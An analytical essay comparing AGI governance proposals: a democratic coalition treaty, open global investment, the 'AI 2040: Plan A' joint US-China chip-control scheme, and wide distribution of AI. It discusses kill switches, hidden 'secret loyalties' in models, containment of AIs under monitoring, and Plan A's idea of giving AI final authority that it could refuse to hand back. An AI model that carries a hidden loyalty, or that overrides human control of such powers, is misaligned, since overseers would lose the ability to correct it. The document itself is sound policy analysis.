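MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government is much stronger at the start, can monitor it and can take it over. A national project would have to worry only about other governments, which might threaten war or withhold the equipment needed to make chips. A coalition that included the main chip-making countries would have even less to fear from outsiders. They nevertheless favour a coalition in this scenario, because its members could resist if one of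 their governments became authoritarian. But if outsiders could do little to stop the coalition, people's freedom would depend heavily on its internal rules.

In a footnote they give a simple model of how a coalition reduces the risk of autocracy. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses, and n leaders would have to conspire to make the project autocratic, the chance that all of them are willing is 0.2^n, or 0.16% for four leaders. The model treats the leaders as independent, although authoritarian movements often spread between countries. If there were a 2% chance that one such movement captured all four governments, the risk would be more than twelve times the model's figure.

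MacAskill and Hadshar would limit the coalition to democracies. They doubt that the United States would accept global democratic control, and fear that insisting on it would lead the country to proceed alone. They also argue that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from moving away from rule by one person. Going from one person to 100 million makes the number of people represented 100 million times larger, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion makes it only about ten times larger. These ratios make the exclusion of more than seven billion people look minor, but for anyone who values collective self-government, each person excluded has lost something.

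Their most controversial argument is that global democracy might make authoritarian rule more likely. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the eight countries most likely to join an AGI coalition, the figure was 31%.

These numbers appear to come from the 2023 survey in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew counted anyone who approved of military rule or of a strong leader free from interference by parliament or the courts. Its headline figure is also 31%, but that is the median across 24 countries, which range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 64% is probably an average weighted by population, which would be more relevant to a world in which each person had one vote.

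The survey is weak evidence about how people would vote on a world government. Pew Research Center asked them about their own countries, and calling a system a good way to govern is different from wanting to adopt it. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, no more than 1% of people in any country suggested replacing it with something undemocratic. A coalition in which 31% of citizens approve of authoritarian rule would itself need strong safeguards.

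### Votes, keys and an expiry date

MacAskill turns these ideas into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need permission to train any other model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations.

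Votes would be allocated by ownership, except that companies could invest but not vote. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that kept to the rules on training would share 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. MacAskill and Hadshar want these weights fixed because AGI could make it possible to create digital citizens or use robots to raise children. Under one person, one vote, a country could then take power by multiplying its population. They reject one vote per country because about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. They admit that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations change.

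The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what limits to place on the AI's basic instructions, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need nearly 15 more percentage points to reach two-thirds of the votes, about as much as all the other founders hold together.

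But the equity that companies buy carries no vote, so everyone else's votes count for more. If companies bought the whole 23% open to later investors, the United States would have 52 of the 77 remaining votes, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds threshold alone. The only remaining check would be the separate requirement that six of the nine founders agree. That requirement is in MacAskill's summary of the proposal but not in the draft treaty's voting rules.

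The proposal includes other safeguards besides voting. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and all the founders' leaders would have kill switches that could shut the centres down. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. The rules for the AI should also prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person.

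Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to models, and a promise that coalition members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they would have to stop training frontier models. A country that refused would lose all trade related to AI. MacAskill hopes these terms would give outsiders less reason to steal the weights or attack the data centres. On the republican view of freedom, though, a country that depended on the coalition's promise would still be dominated unless it could enforce that promise.

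The treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. MacAskill and Hadshar think people will design a better system after more thought and with AI's help. But a project could gain overwhelming power during those five years, and whoever controlled it might see no reason to renegotiate.

Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter on the world-government essay, objected that people often agree more with some foreigners than with their compatriots. Citizens might start voting in national elections mainly to influence the coalition, and the separate democracies would then become one political system with one point of failure. Dukakis preferred a design that could survive several failures at once.

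MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the most desirable feasible option, but he worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and more concentrated power than there would be with well-regulated private companies.

### The Intelsat precedent

The model for the treaty is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States shared a technology in which it was far ahead. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed temporary agreements. The United States wanted to achieve a quick success in the space race, gain influence in developing countries and prevent the telephone company AT&T from monopolising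 satellites.

Voting shares were based on expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start. New members could dilute this, but their combined share could not exceed 17%, and the American share could not fall below 50.5%. (These two limits imply a starting share of nearly 61%, so one of the figures must be slightly off.) Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of those decisions, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe alone could only delay these decisions.

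Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, and its network covered the globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Permanent agreements came into force in 1973. They capped the American share at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT over a transition that lasted until 1979. Governments privatised Intelsat in 2001, after competition from other satellites and fibre-optic cables had weakened it.

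Intelsat shows that the strongest country will sometimes accept a smaller share later in exchange for speed and control at the start. But everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make the same bargain if it expects its lead in AI to grow. If AGI led to an intelligence explosion, the leader's bargaining position might be far stronger in year five than in year one.

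AI also matters more to armed forces than communications satellites did, which makes it harder to share. But the allies have more to bargain with this time. The United States had the technology to build the satellites alone, whereas AI chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by TSMC in Taiwan. Intelsat never became a monopoly, because the Soviet Union launched a small rival, Intersputnik, and several countries built their own systems. An AGI coalition would therefore need a separate agreement with China to stop a race, or something like the proposals for joint American and Chinese control of chips.

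### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting private companies develop AGI while encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy shares in them. He thinks this could work with several companies or with one. It requires less change than a treaty because, when he wrote the paper in June 2025, investors in many countries could already buy shares in some AI developers and their suppliers. He prefers familiar company law to a new international body that might take years to set up and might fail under pressure.

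In his example, a single American company called AGI Corp sells shares around the world. Any one country's holding might be capped at about 20%, and even rivals such as China could invest. Shareholders elect the board and share the profits. The American government sets the safety rules and can block a product or halt development, but it promises not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Other governments can regulate AI products within their borders, and treaties can add rules.

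Bostrom hopes sharing the profits would help keep the peace. If a rival government or members of its elite owned part of AGI Corp, they would gain from its success and have slightly less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Wealthy Americans with shares would have reason to oppose a government takeover. He calls the result "a kind of dual veto", because both the company and the government would have significant power. He doesn't expect this to persuade China to give up its own projects today.

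As a technical safeguard, each foreign government could also hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only if enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold theirs to shut the centres down. MacAskill's kill switches raise the same question of how many countries must agree to a shutdown. If any founding country could use them alone, one hostile or captured government could stop the project. But the more countries that have to agree, the easier it is for a plotter to win over enough of them to block a shutdown.

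Owning shares may still give people very little political voice, because a share of the profits may not bring an equal share of the votes. In Bostrom's example, different classes of share carry one, ten or 1,000 votes. If the public held 99% of the shares with one vote each, and the founders held 1% with 1,000 votes each, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrations and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely, but founders who want to stay in control have good reason to choose an arrangement like this.

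Wealth is also distributed very unevenly, and Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence. He replies that they would have even less over a project owned by the American government, which represents only 4.2% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares, and 0.96 for a project controlled equally by all Americans and by nobody else.

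This comparison is better evidence about who gets the money than about who has power. The first figure measures ownership, and votes would be less evenly spread than ownership if some shares carried more votes than others. People who invest through a fund usually leave the voting to its managers, and Bostrom notes that three firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies. He compares them to elected representatives. But shareholders who sell their shares to pay the rent lose any say in a technology that still affects them, whereas citizens don't have to buy their vote and keep it even if they lose their savings.

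Shareholders also vote as owners, so they might want AGI Corp to charge high prices or sell surveillance tools, even if most of the people affected objected. Bostrom suggests that governments could buy shares for their citizens and let the citizens decide how to vote them, though this would do little for people whose government ignores them. In this model, people without shares mostly have to rely on the laws of their own country and those of the country that hosts the company.

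### If the project's leader tries to seize power

All three designs would put someone in charge of extremely capable AI, and that person might try to use it to take over a country or the world. The person most likely to try this would be different in each design.

| Design | Likely plotter | Main obstacles | How they could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trainer, many distributors | Head of the training body | Government monitors and the distributors' experts | The government is part of the plot, or the training body hides its best model |
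| Coalition of democracies | American president | Other founders' votes, kill switches and parts of the weights | Allies notice too late, or enough of them join in |
| Open global investment | Chief executive | The host government, then the board and shareholders | The chief executive and the president work together |

Davidson's split does the least to stop a plot that begins at the centre. The head of the training body would have the best model, the research agents and the first opportunity to hide a secret loyalty. The distributors could raise the alarm, but the government would have to act on it. If the government were behind the plot, the distributors could resist only with the models they already had. They could resist much better if they held recent weights and had enough chips of their own, which is a reason to accept the greater risk of theft.

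Bostrom's model works better against a chief executive who acts alone, because the host government has police and soldiers and can shut the company down. Shareholders would be much less useful. They could replace the board, but that takes time, and a founder with special shares might outvote them. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that a chief executive could deceive the board, win it over, or ignore it once AGI had arrived. Investors might not object to a leader who kept paying them. If the president and the chief executive conspired, the dual veto would disappear, and the only remaining obstacles would be the foreign keys and any rival AI companies.

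The coalition offers the best protection against a president because it gives other countries control of part of the machinery. If the president sent troops to seize the American data centres, the other founders could switch the centres off and refuse to unlock the weights, and the president would need five of the eight to cooperate. But half of the computers would be on American soil, where engineers might find a way round the switches. And if the model was already running, the plotters might be able to use it before anyone realised what they were doing.

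A careful plotter would avoid sending troops. The draft treaty makes releasing a model a major decision, but it's unclear whether using one inside the project counts as a release. If it doesn't, the United States could decide alone how to use the world's most powerful AI in the months before its release. A president could have it plan a takeover in secret while every public vote followed the rules. To guard against this, the allies would need their own inspectors inside the project, with access to records of what people asked the AI to do.

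The rule against loyalty to one person could also help, because plotters would lose their best tool if the AI refused to plan a coup. But someone would have to confirm that the finished model followed the rule, and Davidson and Hadshar think secret loyalties would be easier to hide when few outside experts can examine the model. Competing projects would have the expertise and a motive to look for them. A leader can stop obeying a rule much more easily than he can get rid of a competitor with its own chips and models, which is Davidson and Hadshar's main reason for preferring several projects. None of these checks would be much use if they took effect only after the leader had a superintelligence.

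## AI 2040: Plan A, joint control of chips with wide use of AI

Anyone who wants to seize power with AI needs a large lead over everyone else. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a plan to stop any company or country from getting one. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the world's AI chips, and competing companies would use those chips to offer AI to everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project.

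The plan is a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. Its authors call it a recommendation rather than a prediction. They assume the American government makes good decisions, but try to have every other country behave as it really would. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it did happen, he thinks the chance of a total catastrophe would be about 15%.

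### From the factory to the inspected data centre

In the story's late 2020s, the American president fears that AI is slipping out of control, but also that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. The president proposes a deal to China, which accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the plan, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

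The two governments would start with new chips. Only a few companies, such as NVIDIA and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Both governments would order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. They would then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide, and sales records would help trace the rest. "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips.

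Each country would move its chips to licensed data centres. Monitoring equipment would show what the chips were doing, and inspectors from the other country would make sure that nobody had tampered with it. Alexander thinks this equipment could be ready in one or two years. According to 80,000 Hours, it would cost a few billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

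The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also describes compute as one of the most promising things to check. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. An inspector in a data centre might notice a forbidden training run but would not see what a drone did with a finished model.

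From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would train stronger models, up to a limit that both governments raised together. In the mid-2030s the companies would stop making the models stronger once they were about as capable as the best human experts, and would use huge numbers of these AIs to work on AI safety and most other problems. Security at the data centres and constant monitoring would keep the AIs contained until researchers could trust them.

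Companies would also have to publish how they train their models. Outsiders could then look for the secret loyalties that worry Davidson and Hadshar, and any company with enough compute could build a comparable model. Publication would give companies less reason to invest in new methods, since rivals could copy them at once. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage. It would rather have progress come from adding chips, because governments can destroy chips if the deal collapses, whereas knowledge of new methods would remain.

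### What people, companies and countries could do

| Layer | Under central control | Open to many |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The United States and China track nearly all AI chips | Many companies and countries can have a share of the compute |
| Training | One limit on capability applies to everyone | Competing companies train their own models |
| Weights | Big companies may not release new open-weight models after 2030 | People can keep the open-weight models they have, and companies publish their methods |
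| Access | Approved models run in licensed data centres | Companies offer them to users worldwide |
| Use | Each country regulates its own companies | Users choose among providers |

An ordinary user would not need a licence for a phone or laptop. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander points out that NVIDIA's H100, an advanced AI chip, costs about $40,000, so cheaper devices don't contain one. To train one frontier model on phones and computers, someone would have to link an estimated 5% to 10% of all those in the world, which nobody could do in secret.

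That could change if factories made many more consumer devices. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, governments might limit it with tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s if there is no AI-driven boom. Users might pay more for a laptop, but could still buy one. The larger loss would be that they couldn't run a new frontier model on it and would have to send every request to somebody else's machines.

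A small company could rent models, build products with them and study the published research, but it could not buy a few AI chips and run them in its own office. Buyers would have to register, accept inspections and get permission to resell, and the chips would have to stay in a secure, registered data centre.

Other countries would follow the rules in return for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls these countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". AI 2040 forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. A Brazilian user might therefore have a Brazilian provider, but that provider would have to stay below a limit negotiated by Washington and Beijing.

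The plan would also control part of the physical economy. Alexander calculates that if the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years. To prevent a new arms race, the countries would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them could monitor.

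By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would have jobs. A "citizen's dividend" would support everyone, rising from $25,000 a year per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Kokotajlo hopes the dividend would spread economic power, but it would also make nearly everyone dependent on a payment that a government might be able to withhold.

### How long the hidden 1.5% gives the deal

AI 2040: Plan A assumes that China hides the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors can't find, and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The paper calculates that this secret project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive strategic advantage. The countries in the deal therefore have roughly ten years to develop AI that people can trust, or longer if inspectors become confident that no secret project exists.

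Whether ten years is right depends heavily on how quickly training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, the rate that Bullock and colleagues cite, after a decade the hidden chips could do work that once required about 33,000 times as many. The plan tries to slow these improvements, but a secret project could read whatever the open companies published. However, one commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that most AI chips break after about five years. If so, the secret project would need a secret supply of new ones.

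Better training methods and chips create another deadline. Once a university's computers are powerful enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could hide the necessary equipment, so inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough. Alexander accepts that stopping technology from reaching this point might require measures that look authoritarian. AI 2040 favours finishing before then.

### Arms-control precedents and the threat to destroy chips

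Treaties also collapse for political reasons. Alexander points to START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. They lasted a few decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and the last one expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that the United States and China should not plan on keeping a deal for fifty years.

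In interview excerpts that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo discusses the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as a precedent, but points out that a president can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, whereas superintelligence could help with that too. He thinks Plan A would work more like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries' staffs were constantly in touch, even while the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project. Under Plan A, hundreds of officials in each government would be in similarly constant contact with the other side.

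The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) expects China to break any agreement to regulate AI. It argues that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union broke nuclear arms control agreements, while countries with the rule of law mostly kept their promises. The inspections in Plan A are meant to answer this objection, but they would help only if someone punished violations.

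The punishment for breaking the deal would be "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side's chips would need regular permission from the other to keep running. If one side broke the deal, the other could withhold permission and destroy the first side's data centres without attacking its homeland. The first side could then do the same.

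In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson explains why so much depends on this threat. The world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. By the estimate he uses, each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than if there had been no deal. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government that needed several days to detect cheating and decide what to do could be too late.

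Davidson also doubts that the injured side would carry out the threat. China might leave a cheating United States alone for fear of losing its own data centres in return, just as fear of retaliation deters countries from using nuclear weapons. Acting would also weaken China's relative position. The plan gives the United States 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, but the reserves that each keeps in safe storage are split 80% to 8%. If everything outside those reserves were destroyed, the United States would go from having about twice as much compute as China to having ten times as much.

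Davidson suggests two remedies. AI systems could automatically destroy the data centres when they detected a violation, but this would take a decision about war away from people. Alternatively, governments could stop adding chips and let training methods improve slowly, so that a collapse would be less explosive. Davidson leans towards trying the second remedy first, although he thinks that adding chips might make AI easier to align. He remains sympathetic to the plan.

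### Giving AI the final say

Once researchers are very confident that AI is trustworthy, around 2040 in the story, governments would give AI what the plan calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. AI would have the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers, and people would keep control of policy. Alexander says the American president and China's leader would still make everyday decisions, but if someone attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. AI 2040: Plan A argues that by then the main danger would come from people who start wars, break treaties or seize power. Kokotajlo adds that governments could postpone the transfer for as long as they had doubts.

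This would protect voters from a president who tried to rule by force, but it would also take the final decision away from them. If two candidates each claimed to have won an American election and to command the nuclear weapons, the AI would have to decide which to obey. In China, an AI that blocked every violent attempt to overthrow the government might protect a dictatorship from its own people. Before the transfer, people would debate whether AI should follow government orders, humanity's general will or moral truths it discovers for itself. Alexander expects each country would probably give its AI its own values, or let companies and individuals choose.

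Voters could agree to the transfer, much as a drinker gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard, but people born later would not have agreed to it. If the AI had to return its powers on request, a usurper might make the request. If it could refuse, later generations could not govern themselves in these matters. Axios reported that leaders of AI companies were already arguing in public in November 2026 about whether people should ever give AI such power.

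### Disputes between the two governments

Unlike MacAskill's draft treaty, Plan A has no detailed voting rules. In its story, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for models to keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

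*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement should provide something better than a shouting match between the strongest parties. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute system that is supposed to limit what countries can gain through raw power. A government would be reluctant to give its main rival the power to cripple its economy without knowing how the two would first try to settle disagreements. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks open research and the threat of destruction would be an improvement even without one.

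Regulators might also be too slow. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company publishing too little about a new technique. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints, and by the time it acts, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. The commenter would rather dismantle the factories that make AI chips, arguing that machines are easier to control than ideas. Kokotajlo said this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of chips would give its owner a greater advantage if few other chips existed.

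It may be hard to find terms that both countries would accept. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a deal giving China the chance to catch up would appeal to Beijing but repel Washington, while one that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. China's leaders also have interests that their citizens don't share. A commenter pointed out that the deal could make ordinary Chinese people much richer while reducing their leaders' power over them. The reply was that losing the race could cost those leaders all of their power, and perhaps their lives.

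### Power in two capitals

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes critics at length, including Ramez Naam. Naam accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarian rule but calls its actual proposals "profoundly authoritarian". Zvi answers that Naam compares the plan with a world in which AI develops at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. Naam doubts that the runaway progress the plan is meant to prevent is possible, and someone who shares that doubt has little reason to accept the plan's restrictions.

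Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure how fast AI will progress, but he thinks Plan A improves on other proposals for a pause in one way. A government that can shut down everyone's compute, including its own, has less opportunity for abuse than one that can cut off people it dislikes and exempt itself. This arrangement restrains how each government treats the other more than how it treats its own citizens. If an American president used permitted models to spy on Americans, China would have little reason to sacrifice its own data centres in response.

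A government could also adopt the controls without the protections. Alexander concedes that it might ban new open-weight models but never require companies to publish their methods. Foreign providers might not help its citizens much, because in his experience foreign companies always comply when the United States tells them to block American users.

Kokotajlo admits in the 80,000 Hours interview that open research would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. He claims that power would be less concentrated under Plan A than under the other plans his group considered, but he doesn't expect it to be less concentrated than it is today. He acknowledges in a reply to critics that a complete shutdown of AI development might do better. In an unrestrained race, he expects one to three companies to end up with most of the power.

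### Would it become a surveillance state?

Alexander replies that the rules would mainly affect chip factories, their customers and data centres. The United States already imposes similar rules on companies that make or sell addictive medicines such as Xanax, and has not become a dystopia. He guesses that the plan would move the chip industry from about the middle to the top 5% of industries by regulatory burden, and might raise chip prices by a few percent. He thinks the ban on new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom, but that nobody would enforce it by searching people's computers.

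Alexander adds that much of what people fear has already happened. Banks monitor ordinary payments. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the killer's account for violent posts. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company decided not to.

His comparison with medicines works well for chip factories but less well for people's conversations with AI. He mentions that pharmacies record each sale of these medicines in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The equivalent for AI would be a record of what each person asked.

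*Is it Actually a Deal?* focuses on this danger. To check how data centres use their chips, governments would gain physical access to the data passing through them, including readable requests and answers. Kokotajlo wants data centres that serve customers to remain private, and the plan calls for "zero data retention", under which providers don't store conversations. But the critique reports that this full protection would cover at most the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, or about one for every 80,000 people. Another 100 million would have only "probabilistic" protection, and up to 100 billion would have none. The plan also has no mechanism to punish a government that ignores the privacy rules, although it has one for a government that starts a forbidden training run.

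One commenter replied that the American government could already, in theory, watch conversations with models on large companies' servers. Another answered that the government currently has to demand the records from a company, and would have to lie about its reasons if it had no good ones. Direct access to the hardware would remove the company's chance to object.

Competition might help protect privacy, since companies with equally capable models could try to attract customers by offering more of it. Kokotajlo has also said that the plan would still work with much more zero-retention use and without the ban on open-weight models. The chip deal therefore doesn't depend on the most serious threats to privacy, but a government that wanted to spy on its citizens would have little reason to remove them.

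### How close governments and companies have come

Some controls on chips already exist. In January 2026, according to Alexander, the Trump administration required chipmakers to identify certain customers, certify that the chips would be physically secure and have an outside laboratory test them. These rules were part of a policy for selling some chips to China. In May the think tank CNAS (2026) recommended checking where chips are to keep them from unauthorised users.

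In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress proposes conditional pacing. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research were too risky, and companies that crossed those thresholds would have reason to move chips and staff to safer research or to new uses of AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends developing the technology for checking compliance now, so that it is ready if rivals ever agree to a deal.

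Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines possible legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That delay is far shorter than Plan A's decade, and Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the outline "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

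Kokotajlo has moved closer to this approach. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. Timewell (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's group published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August and that Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

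Joint inspections would still need direct negotiations. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* argues that unofficial talks between experts from the two countries are valuable but can't replace talks between governments.

Britain hopes to start with shared principles. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. None of these would require countries to let a rival count their chips. Burnham also wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, which would be hard to reconcile with the transfer of power that Plan A imagines for 2040.

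## Giving everyone a powerful AI of their own

Under Plan A, two governments would guard the chips so that nobody could get far ahead. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wants to achieve a balance of power with far fewer controls, by giving everyone a superintelligence of their own. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026, he argues that wide distribution is the main safeguard. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he worried more about centralisation than about any specific risk that others discuss.

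### How a balance of power might keep people safe

Zuckerberg starts from three principles: individual empowerment is the source of prosperity, the main purpose of superintelligence is invention, and a balance of power is the foundation of safety. The first two explain why he wants people to have the technology, and the third is his answer to those who think it is too dangerous to share.

He imagines that one person has a superintelligent lawyer and can win in court even when they are in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he thinks, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any computer system, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair the weaknesses in those systems.

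Zuckerberg does not believe a single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people want incompatible things and it would have to favour some people over others. He would rather have billions of agents, each pursuing its own user's goals, and several companies whose models have different values. He thinks it would be most dangerous for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

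The lawyer example depends on the court. Two equally good lawyers can balance each other because a judge makes both follow the same rules and neither can win by striking first. Outside a courtroom, an attacker can choose the time and the target, so a defender with equally good tools may still be at a disadvantage.

Zuckerberg accepts some limits on distribution. He supports American export controls on chips, which slow foreign developers, and wants governments to control dangerous physical materials. He also wants companies to give the American government early versions of their models during training, so that it can repair critical systems before public release. But he opposes a fixed review period for every model, and warns that a delay of even a month could endanger the American lead.

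He also says that those who stop criminals must always have more power than the criminals. The police and the armed forces would have more compute than an attacker, and sometimes better models. This makes his plan more plausible, but public safety would then depend partly on the state being stronger than everyone else, and the public would still need protection from the state.

### Objections to a single ruler

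Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, argued in his July 2026 essay *All Watched Over* that neither a person nor an AI should rule alone. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* had tentatively suggested that AI systems might one day decide how to share out resources among people. Barak sees this as close to a benevolent dictatorship. He argues that the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, and that a model's good character can't replace them.

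Barak takes the dangers of AI seriously, but points out that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedom. There were many Soviet spies in America in the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. He thinks that, in hindsight, the loss of freedom was not worth it. Those threats were limited, though, and Americans could still change course afterwards. They might not be able to after an attack that killed most people or a permanent seizure of power.

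Barak is also less confident than Zuckerberg that the technology will spread. Computers became small and cheap in the 1970s, but AI improves with more compute, data and electricity, so the best models need ever larger data centres. He fears that power will become concentrated by default, and doubts that a society can reach a decentralised future by centralised means.

Vitalik Buterin has a more detailed programme for making wide access safe, which he calls d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, so that nobody needs to watch everyone. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) compares this to giving sheep armour instead of hunting down all the wolves. He would still slow down the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty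 on the most advanced hardware.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine have a similar plan, which they sum up as avert, diffuse and democratise. Society would build defences against catastrophe, such as checks on DNA orders. It would spread AI tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, including models that run on people's own machines. It would also strengthen elections, courts and legislatures. Drago and Laine put defence first because they expect a catastrophe to create overwhelming demand for central control. They want to keep people economically useful for as long as possible because governments and companies that don't need people's work have less reason to look after them.

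### How small each advance would have to be

This approach depends on developers sharing each new model, and a developer with a large enough lead could keep its model to itself. Michael Dickens has sketched a way to prevent this, although he expects superintelligence to end liberal democracy by default and would rather pause development. Everyone would first get an AI assistant that was capable but not superintelligent. Developers would then build a slightly better model, but not one strong enough to defeat all the earlier ones combined, and give that to everyone too, repeating the process indefinitely. A developer that kept a new model for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it could not win.

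Suppose that strength is the number of chips multiplied by the quality of the model running on them, and that one developer has 10% of the world's chips while everyone else has 90%. If the developer's new model is twice as good as the old one, which everyone else still runs, its strength is 20 against their 90, and this condition holds. If the new model is ten times as good, the developer has 100 against 90 and could win. The largest safe advance therefore depends on the developer's share of the chips.

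| Developer's share of chips | New model must be less than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times as good |
| 10% | 9 times as good |
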